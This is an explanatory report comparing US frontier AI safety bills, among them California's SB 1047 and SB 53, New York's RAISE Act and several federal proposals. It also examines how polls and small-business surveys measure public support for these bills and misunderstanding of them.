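# How the Public and Small Firms Form Opinions on AI Safety Bills

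## What the bills require and what counts as misunderstanding them

A frontier AI bill places safety duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers in the United States have written such bills since 2024, first in California and New York and later in Congress. The bills usually require developers to publish a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass harm, and report serious incidents. Some also require outside audits or let the government stop a release. Most of these duties apply only above a coverage threshold, a level of computing power, spending or revenue that few companies reach.

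Polling firms, advocacy groups and trade associations ask voters and small-business owners what they think of these bills, but most respondents have not read one. A bill's supporters can say that worried business owners misunderstand it, and its opponents can say the same of voters who approve of it. Testing either claim requires comparing what people believe about the bill with what it contains.

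### From SB 1047 to the federal proposals

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build a way to shut it down. The bill also barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a weapon such as a biological one, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

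The replacement, SB 53, became law exactly a year later. It relies on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and banned some releases. SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, according to *What They Are Saying*, a summary from the office of its sponsor, Sen. Scott Wiener. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. But all frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a "transparency report" on each new frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

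New York amended its law after the governor had signed it. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, used tests much like those of SB 1047: more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations" that lacked specificity. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. They replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue line and lowered the penalties, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act*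 (2026) had anticipated. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the new cap as $1 million per violation. For the three months between the two signings, the enacted statute differed from the version that everybody involved expected to apply, so a New Yorker who accurately described one in February 2026 could have been wrong about the other.

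Congress has passed nothing comparable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan now has a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act of Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

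| Bill | Who falls under it | Main duties | Penalties and enforcement | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost; separate line for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%; damages; court orders | Vetoed September 2024 |
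| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as signed (New York) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Safety protocol, incident reports | Up to $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Replaced before it took effect |
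| RAISE Act as amended | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53, with oversight by the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million per violation, by Morrison Foerster's account | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (federal) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; then a safety framework and yearly audit; then continuing outside assessment | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | In House committee; Trahan has revised it |
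| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Evaluation by independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | Government may block dangerous models | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release; independent verifiers | No release without approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies; government safety standards | Civil penalties, emergency orders, liability for models' unintended acts against third parties | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

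The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both thresholds to move up a tier, so a heavily funded startup with no sales stays in the bottom tier however much it spends.

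### Preemption

Preemption means federal law overriding state law, and in this debate it refers to proposals to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports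 that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026. That month Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft with a three-year override, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill narrowed the override to catastrophic-risk rules like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan stressed that it left alone state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. By early December, however, none of the three leading federal bills would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

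### One small firm and one laboratory

Suppose a twelve-person company sells scheduling software to dental clinics and pays an AI laboratory for access to a chatbot, which it builds into the software. SB 1047 would have given this company no duties, because it defined a "developer" as whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it on a very large scale. The bill would also have voided contract terms that passed a laboratory's liability on to customers in exchange for access. SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act also put their duties on whoever trained the model, and the three December proposals regulate developers too, so the company has nothing to file under any of them.

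The July FRONTIER Act could affect a small firm even if the firm isn't subject to it. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 under a final one. If the firm's scheduling software ran on that model, the firm would have to find another supplier quickly.

Now let the same firm drop the chatbot and download an open model, one whose developer publishes the numerical parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can run and alter it. The firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on the firm's own data. Whether that makes the firm a developer turns on how much computing it does. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of appointment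 records, the sum is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is around thirty hours of work for one current data-centre chip, which would probably cost less than a few hundred dollars to rent. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in their own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The firm would need about 700,000 times as many operations to reach the first threshold. It also has no obligations under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because it has not itself trained anything near 10²⁶ operations.

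The July *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is slightly less clear on this case than SB 1047, which left no doubt because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The act's 10²⁶ figure includes the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the open model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, somebody could argue that the firm's altered copy is a frontier model and the firm its developer. The argument looks weak, because the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model using that quantity of computing power, which describes the laboratory rather than a firm that added thirty chip-hours. Even if a court accepted the argument, the firm would be in the lowest tier, where it would have to write transparency and incident reports but would not face audits.

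The bills are easier to apply to the laboratory. Suppose it trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of $200 million, earns $3 billion a year, and over three years has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development. SB 1047 would have applied in full, including its requirements for a safety protocol, audits, shutdown capability and incident reports, and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The civil penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million, and the penalty for a later one $60 million, in addition to damages. The original RAISE Act would also have covered the laboratory, which meets both its computing and cost thresholds. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the laboratory counts as a large developer and must publish and follow a safety framework and submit reports.

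Under the July FRONTIER Act, the same laboratory counts as "very large" and has the duties of all three tiers, including giving a licensed outside verifier access to its records at any time. A violation lasting thirty days could cost it $30 million, and defying an emergency order for thirty days could cost it $300 million. Trahan's revision keeps independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would make the laboratory wait for approval before releasing a model. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models before the company deploys them even internally.

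The thresholds in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act do not depend on headcount. Twelve people with a rich backer who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would be frontier developers under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act, though they would be in the lighter tiers while their revenue stayed small. SB 1047 had no lighter tier, so if their computing cost passed $100 million, they would have had the same duties as a large laboratory. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and not on startups. That is a reasonable guess about who will spend enough to qualify, but the text has no exemption for startups as such.

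SB 1047 would have affected some small firms. Its whistleblower rules covered a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well, so a twelve-person company that tested models for a laboratory could not have stopped its staff from reporting dangers to the Attorney General. An audit firm could have faced penalties for misrepresenting what it found. Defenders of the bill could therefore accurately say that it put no *developer* duties on ordinary users of AI, but not that it left small businesses unaffected.

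A business owner might also worry that officials will lower the thresholds later, but both bills limit their power to do so. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing figures every year from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation. The July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce official in charge raise its thresholds but not lower them. A future legislature could change either arrangement, and whether it would is a matter of political judgment.

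### Not knowing, being wrong and disagreeing

In public opinion research, a *cue* is information about who supports or opposes a policy, which a person uses in place of knowledge of its content. Someone who opposes a bill because her party's senators do has followed a cue. She may have no false beliefs about the bill and simply trust the senators. Pollsters can measure a cue's effect with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to versions of a question with or without the cue. If net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

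A *pseudo-opinion* is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no view on the matter before being asked. The answer is not necessarily random. A person who has never heard of the RAISE Act may say yes to "safety requirements for powerful AI" because safety sounds good, and might give the same answer next week.

A *misperception* is a belief about what a bill says or does that its text or the evidence shows to be false. It is the term people most often apply too broadly. Suppose three small-firm owners tell a pollster they oppose SB 53 because it is bad for startups. The first had not heard of the law and picked an answer that sounded businesslike. The second believes that every company using a chatbot must file a safety report with the state. The third knows about the 10²⁶ and revenue thresholds and expects the big laboratories to recover their compliance costs by charging customers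 more. Only the second owner has a misperception. The first has no belief about what the law does, and the third has a forecast that economists might or might not share. A poll that records only "oppose" does not distinguish among the three, and a fact sheet about the thresholds would give the third owner no new information.

Quizzes about a bill's content are a limited measure of misunderstanding because people guess. Suppose 60% of people answer a true-or-false question about who must file reports under SB 53 correctly and 40% answer it incorrectly. If nobody guessed, 40% of the public holds a false belief. But the result would be the same if 20% knew the answer, 80% guessed evenly between the two options, and nobody held a false belief. Offering a "don't know" option or asking how sure people are narrows the range of possible rates of false belief, though some people will still guess and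 some who hold a false belief will not reveal it.

To check the statement "this bill covers small startups," one has to specify the bill, the version, and what counts as a small startup, then compare the startup with the bill's threshold. The statement is false of every law and bill in the table for a firm that only uses AI models, but true of several for a well-funded twelve-person startup that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Surveys seldom separate firms that train models from firms that only use them. They usually group firms by number of employees. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, counts any business with fewer than 250 employees as small, whether it builds models or buys access to them.

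Whether a belief about a bill is accurate depends on the version of the bill as well as the firm. "The FRONTIER Act overrides state AI safety laws" was accurate in July 2026 but inaccurate by December. Someone who still believed it in late December would have a misperception in the strict sense, but an outdated one, and a researcher would be wrong to mark a July answer against the December text. States also regulate particular uses of AI, and the July FRONTIER Act expressly preserved their power to do so. An owner who says "AI rules apply to my business" may be thinking of one of those state laws and be right.

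"This bill will harm startups" is a forecast, and the text of the bills can't settle it. Laboratories might raise their prices or hold back open models, which would hurt young companies that build on those models. Safer models might also make clients more willing to buy from young companies. People who have read all of SB 53 can disagree about which effect is larger without either side being misinformed. Evidence could eventually show such a forecast to be false, but only after a law has been in force long enough for patterns to appear in prices and company formation, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

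The two kinds of claim often come together. When a startup owner says, "This bill will ruin startups because each of them will have to pay for an audit," the forecast rests on a premise that can be checked. Under the July FRONTIER Act, that premise is false for nearly every startup, since the audit duty begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. To find out what the owner thinks, researchers would have to ask about the audit first and the harm second, then see whether the owner still worries about harm after learning who has to pay for an audit.

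## Four accounts of what public support for AI safety bills means

Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 80% in polls from August and September 2024. The groups that paid for these polls and the polls' critics disagreed about both the wording and what the answers meant. Some believe voters have a firm wish for safety rules, which will show up in answers to any fair question. Others think the wish is vague and would disappear if voters were told the drawbacks. Political scientists have long argued that voters can reach sound views on laws they have not read by noticing who supports those laws. The two sides of the AI debate also accuse each other of misleading the public.

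### A settled demand for safety

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, makes the fullest case that public demand is real. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, designed to answer the objection that people support safety only because nobody has mentioned the alternative. In most of the policy questions, respondents chose between two approaches, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Voters also preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems, so they were not simply choosing the strictest option.

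The 78% figure comes from an easy test, a choice between standards and no regulation at all, which few politicians propose. The choice between required and voluntary government review is closer to the dispute in Congress, and respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters still chose rules when told that the United States might lose its lead. Researchers at the University of Maryland had people judge the arguments on both sides before answering. On a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, majorities found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% still backed the treaty.

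Andrew Doris is policy director of the Secure AI Project, which advocates AI safety laws. Commenting on a Massachusetts poll in GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), he said he thinks people feel powerless about AI and "want to exert what power they have through their elected representatives". On this view, voters can support a bill without knowing what is in it. They can want AI laboratories inspected without having heard of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, just as they can want restaurants inspected without having read the hygiene code.

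The backers of SB 1047 read their polls this way. In a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said the veto exposed "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". Brad Carson, a former congressman building a political coalition for AI rules, likewise cites "overwhelming voter support for guardrails" in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

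The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has sometimes claimed more. When the AI company Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, took its *Poll* on those changes to show that Californians rejected them, including the removal of a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division. This claim about details is much harder to defend, because someone who first heard of the Division during the survey can hardly have had a settled view on removing it.

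### Support that fades when costs appear

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a rival poll in August 2024. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that likely voters "express great concern" about what bills such as SB 1047 would do to innovation and jobs. Before asking for their views, the survey told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. More respondents then opposed the bill than supported it. The reasoning behind such a poll is that voters who approve of "safety" have considered a law's benefits but not yet who pays for it.

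Business groups think many people would bear the costs of SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would deter small businesses and startups from building tools on open-source models. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said the bill's impact "goes far beyond 'Big Tech'". The coverage thresholds do not fully answer this argument, which concerns indirect costs as well as legal duties.

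The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank sceptical of heavy technology regulation, makes the narrower complaint that a lopsided question cannot measure voters' anxieties. It grants that those anxieties are real and does not say that voters secretly oppose regulation. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026) that asked people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. Most chose the workers, which in ITIF's view "tells us nothing about what people actually want from AI policy". The survey was about jobs and election messages, but the objection applies equally to a question that pits safety against recklessness.

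Ballot measures are a useful comparison because campaigns tell voters about a proposal's drawbacks before they vote. The journalist Nate Cohn has pointed out that when four Democratic-leaning states voted on background checks for gun buyers, support fell far short of the 80% to 90% found in national polls. A contributor to The Hill replied that the measures still won in three of the four. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) summarises research that found a strong correlation between issue polls and ballot results, with tentative signs that the errors depend on how the question is put and whether the measure would change the status quo, as a frontier AI bill would. Sceptics can therefore expect a campaign to shrink the majorities in AI polls, but the gun measures are weak evidence that it would reverse them.

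Support can also be shallow in that people care more about other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong AI rules but ranks the issue low compared with others, and AIPI itself described AI in 2024 as less salient than other political topics. A legislator may be able to ignore such a majority with little political consequence, even if no argument would change its members' minds.

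Evidence is mixed on whether public support falls when people hear the trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey for the nonprofit Fathom in which support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% once it meant giving up some American control. Support for child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards held up when respondents heard the costs. Business groups also sometimes take poll answers at face value. TechNet's *New poll*, from an association of technology executives, presents a large majority for a single national AI policy as what voters want. If people who have not read SB 1047 cannot give a useful answer about it, their answers about national policy are open to the same doubt.

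### Judging a bill by its backers

Samuel Popkin, a political scientist, argued that voters can be competent without knowing the names and contents of bills. According to Wikisum's *Popkin*, a summary of his book *The Reasoning Voter*, he argued that people pick up political information as a by-product of daily life. Homeowners, for example, learn about interest rates because they have mortgages. People also discuss the news with friends, come to trust some public figures, and keep track of how each party has performed. Popkin called this "low-information rationality". He mainly wrote about how people choose candidates, but the same reasoning applies to laws, since a voter who knows whom she trusts may not need to read the text.

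In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that people can learn from a speaker when they believe the speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests. If interests differ, something else, such as a penalty for lying, has to make honesty likely. Lupia's study of a California vote on insurance reform is the best-known evidence that voters can use endorsements well.

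Voters had plenty of endorsements to go by on SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a survey that Colson wrote with Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of the bill. One question listed the bill's supporters, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large service workers' union. It also listed opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and many startups. Party was a poor guide, because a Democratic senator had written the bill and Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it. The companies' positions were more informative about the theory that big AI companies had designed the bill to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, observes that OpenAI, Meta and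 Google all opposed it, which counts against that theory.

An endorser may have reasons that the voter does not share. Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, wrote that members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 out of a general dislike of AI, and that some dismissed the catastrophic risks it addressed. A voter who shares that dislike can safely follow the actors. But if a voter likes AI and worries about biological weapons, the actors' position on SB 1047 would match the voter's own only by luck, and following them might mislead the voter on the next bill.

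People can come to support a candidate or bill because a group they distrust opposes it. In 2026 the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reported that Bores gained support after the attacks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that the backlash had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law. The group's own position is also hard to infer from whom it attacked. In CNBC's *What AI companies want*, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto cited its support for the RAISE Act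 as evidence that it does not oppose state laws.

### False claims from either side

Supporters of SB 1047 said that industry had frightened people with claims about burdens the bill did not impose. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identifies four disputed subjects: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, when they could face perjury charges, which models needed a shutdown switch, and which companies the bill covered. On perjury, the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener answered that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", since perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he also told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a prominent Democratic critic, that some of her claims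 were inaccurate.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, rejected the accusation in a letter to Wiener, saying that its concerns were substantive and objecting to the label "fearmongers". It argued that even early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it cited several that had raised such sums from investors, which does not show that they spent that much on computing for one model. The firm also said that the bill would cover anyone who modified a covered model, because the clause on modified copies had no threshold. Brookings replies that this misreads the definition of "developer". Misreading a long bill is not necessarily lying, but a startup founder who believes the misreading is as misinformed as one who believes a lie.

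Industry makes the same charge in return. In Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the heads of Leading the Future promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

Governor Newsom made a more specific version of this argument in his veto message, writing that people might get "a false sense of security" about how well the law controlled AI because SB 1047 covered only the largest models. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anybody sincerely holds this view, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave smaller models alone. But even if Newsom was insincere, voters may have expected too much of the bill.

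There are signs that they could have. AIPI's 2026 survey found 86% in favour of a "guaranteed" off switch for the most powerful systems, without specifying how one would work. SB 1047's final text required a shutdown capability only for models still under the developer's control, which excluded copies of an open model that other people had already downloaded. In Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Olle spoke of regulating AI "so that it's safe for consumers", although the bill's main duties concerned catastrophes rather than consumer harms. The same release cited David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) as showing that 77% of Californians favoured the bill. Respondents to that poll, held in May, had heard that the Attorney General could hold a company accountable for failing to test. By the time the bill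 reached Newsom's desk in September, as Brookings explains, an amendment had limited such lawsuits to cases where critical harm had occurred or was imminent, so the 77% had approved of a stronger bill than the final one.

### Where the accounts fit together and where they conflict

Olle believes that the public firmly wants AI safety rules and that technology companies ran a campaign of "fear and false information". Both can be true only if the campaign mostly failed to persuade the public, as she says it did. It may have worked on politicians instead. Brookings thinks misrepresentations probably helped remove one of the bill's safety standards. Astral Codex Ten cites a report that Pelosi and members of Congress relied on an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which supporters say misdescribed the shutdown rule. A voter who then used the sensible shortcut of following Pelosi's advice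 could still have formed a view based on an error.

People can also firmly want oversight and have no view on a particular bill. AIPI concedes in the web version of *The AI Safety Majority* that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question". In its survey, 57% supported banning local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. AIPI takes this as proof that people want rules, though a sceptic could take it as proof that they had no fixed opinion about bans. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a majority would turn against a bill after hearing an *accurate* account of its costs.

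Opposition to the bill as the California Chamber's poll described it might show that support is shallow, or only that false statements lower it. A Chamber spokesperson told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill, while Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The size of the fines was realistic, but the description of who would pay them was not. Under the bill's cap on first penalties, only a company that had spent at least $200 million on computing for one model could have owed $20 million, and few people would call such a company a small startup.

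Popkin's followers would agree with the sceptics that answers shift when people learn more, but not about what the shift means. Colson and Ball's survey found a narrower lead for SB 1047 when the question named supporters and opponents than when it described the bill and the arguments. The people whose answers shifted might have moved closer to the view they would hold after reading the bill, or further from it. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who had read the bill.

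The table shows what each account implies for four questions that evidence can address. The accounts' proponents have not answered every question, so some entries are inferences from their arguments. The account based on false claims has two rows because its rival versions imply opposite effects from correcting those claims.

| Account | Does wording reverse majorities? | Do party cues override content? | Do false beliefs change support? | Do small firms' fears match their legal exposure? |
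|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled demand for safety | No, if the description is accurate; it changes only their size | No; majorities in both parties hold | Little, because support does not rest on details | Mostly no; the duties fall on large developers |
| Shallow support | Yes, once people hear realistic costs | Probably, once the parties take clear sides | Yes; people who think a bill is free will drop it when they learn the price | Only in part; the main worry is indirect cost |
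| Judging by backers | Sometimes, when people do not know who is on each side | Yes, but usually towards the view an informed voter would hold | Little, if trustworthy endorsers are easy to identify | Roughly, if owners follow groups that know the bill and share their interests |
| False claims by industry | Yes, when the question includes invented burdens | Only where party leaders repeat the claims | Yes; they lower support, and correction raises it | No; fears exceed exposure |
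| Overselling by safety advocates | Possibly, when the question states a bill's limits | No clear prediction | Yes; they raise support, and correction lowers it | No clear prediction |

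## Whether voters hold an opinion before the question describes the bill

A pollster asking about SB 1047 has to describe it first, because many respondents will never have heard of it. Their answers then reflect both what they already thought about AI and what the pollster just told them. If respondents had no view beforehand, two pollsters who describe the bill differently may get opposite results from the same public.

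### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Asking people about something invented can show how readily they answer without a prior view. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70% of respondents had chosen an opinion on the fictitious "Metallic Metals Act". Researchers who later looked for the records of Gill's survey could not find them, so the figure is little more than an anecdote.

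Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether they wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. One third of respondents gave a firm opinion for or against, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about a magazine article that retold the story. Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions.

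In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tried to find out why Americans give opinions on issues that do not exist. They ran a split-sample experiment on three invented public issues, then repeated it. They concluded that people answered largely because they felt pressure to, both from the phrasing of the question and from how interviewers dealt with "don't know". Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that did not exist.

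The same pressure affects polls on real issues. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of earlier research, Smith (1981) reports that the share of people saying "don't know" typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points when interviewers offer it as an option. In a 1978 experiment that asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 22.4% said they didn't know when the interviewer mentioned that option, compared with 4.7% when the interviewer didn't. Smith also describes a 1950s study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which people who had a basic fact about an issue wrong gave opinions on it just as often as people who had it right.

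Political scientists have long disagreed about how common such answers are on real issues. The argument began with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. It concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even about matters that politicians had fought over for years. By Smith's account, people's answers two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean complete consistency. Yet the national percentage giving each answer hardly changed, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change.

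Converse proposed that some people had a fixed view and the rest answered at random. Suppose 40 of 100 people have a fixed view on a housing policy and the other 60 in effect toss a coin at each interview. Between the first and second interviews, about 30 of the coin-tossers will switch sides and 30 will repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switched must be a coin-tosser, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. The 70 who did not switch include both types, so their second and third answers should be partly related. The model predicted the actual correlations almost perfectly on a question about power and housing, and fairly closely on the others.

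Critics disputed Converse's explanation for inconsistent survey answers. John Pierce and Douglas Rose, in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans held true attitudes. They argued that someone's answers can vary between interviews while the underlying attitude stays the same. Others attributed the inconsistency to imprecise survey questions. Smith thought both sides made their distinctions too sharp. For instance, Converse's definition seems to count a sincere, on-the-spot response as a non-attitude when the person understands the question but has never considered the issue.

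Many respondents to a poll on SB 1047 probably form their opinion when they hear the question. Bishop gave people little more than a title to react to, but anyone asked about SB 1047 hears about safety tests, fines, or both. An on-the-spot reaction to safety tests is decent evidence of how a person feels about them, but weaker evidence of how that person feels about SB 1047, which contained too much to describe in a paragraph.

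### How many people have heard of the bills

Hardly any pollsters have measured whether voters hold an opinion on an AI safety bill before the question describes it. The California Chamber's pollster, Rosenblatt, asked voters how much they had heard about artificial intelligence, and 87% said "a lot" or "some". He then asked about SB 1047 without first asking whether they had heard of it. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) has fifteen questions, none of them on awareness. The national YouGov poll that the bill's supporters commissioned, published as Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), has no awareness question either. No comparable figures seem to exist for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act.

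Surveys do measure how familiar people are with AI in general. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that 69% of Americans had read or heard a lot or some about recent developments, and 31% little or nothing. Among independents, 53% had heard a lot or some. By early 2026, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The two surveys offered different answer options, so their results do not form a trend.

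Familiarity with the companies is more uneven. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) showed 2,187 registered voters a list of firms in March 2026 and asked which they had heard of. Of these voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with no more than a high-school diploma. Someone who has not heard of Anthropic is unlikely to have heard of a state law written for Anthropic and a few of its competitors. Awareness of SB 53 or the RAISE Act is therefore probably well below half, though this is a guess based on awareness of the companies.

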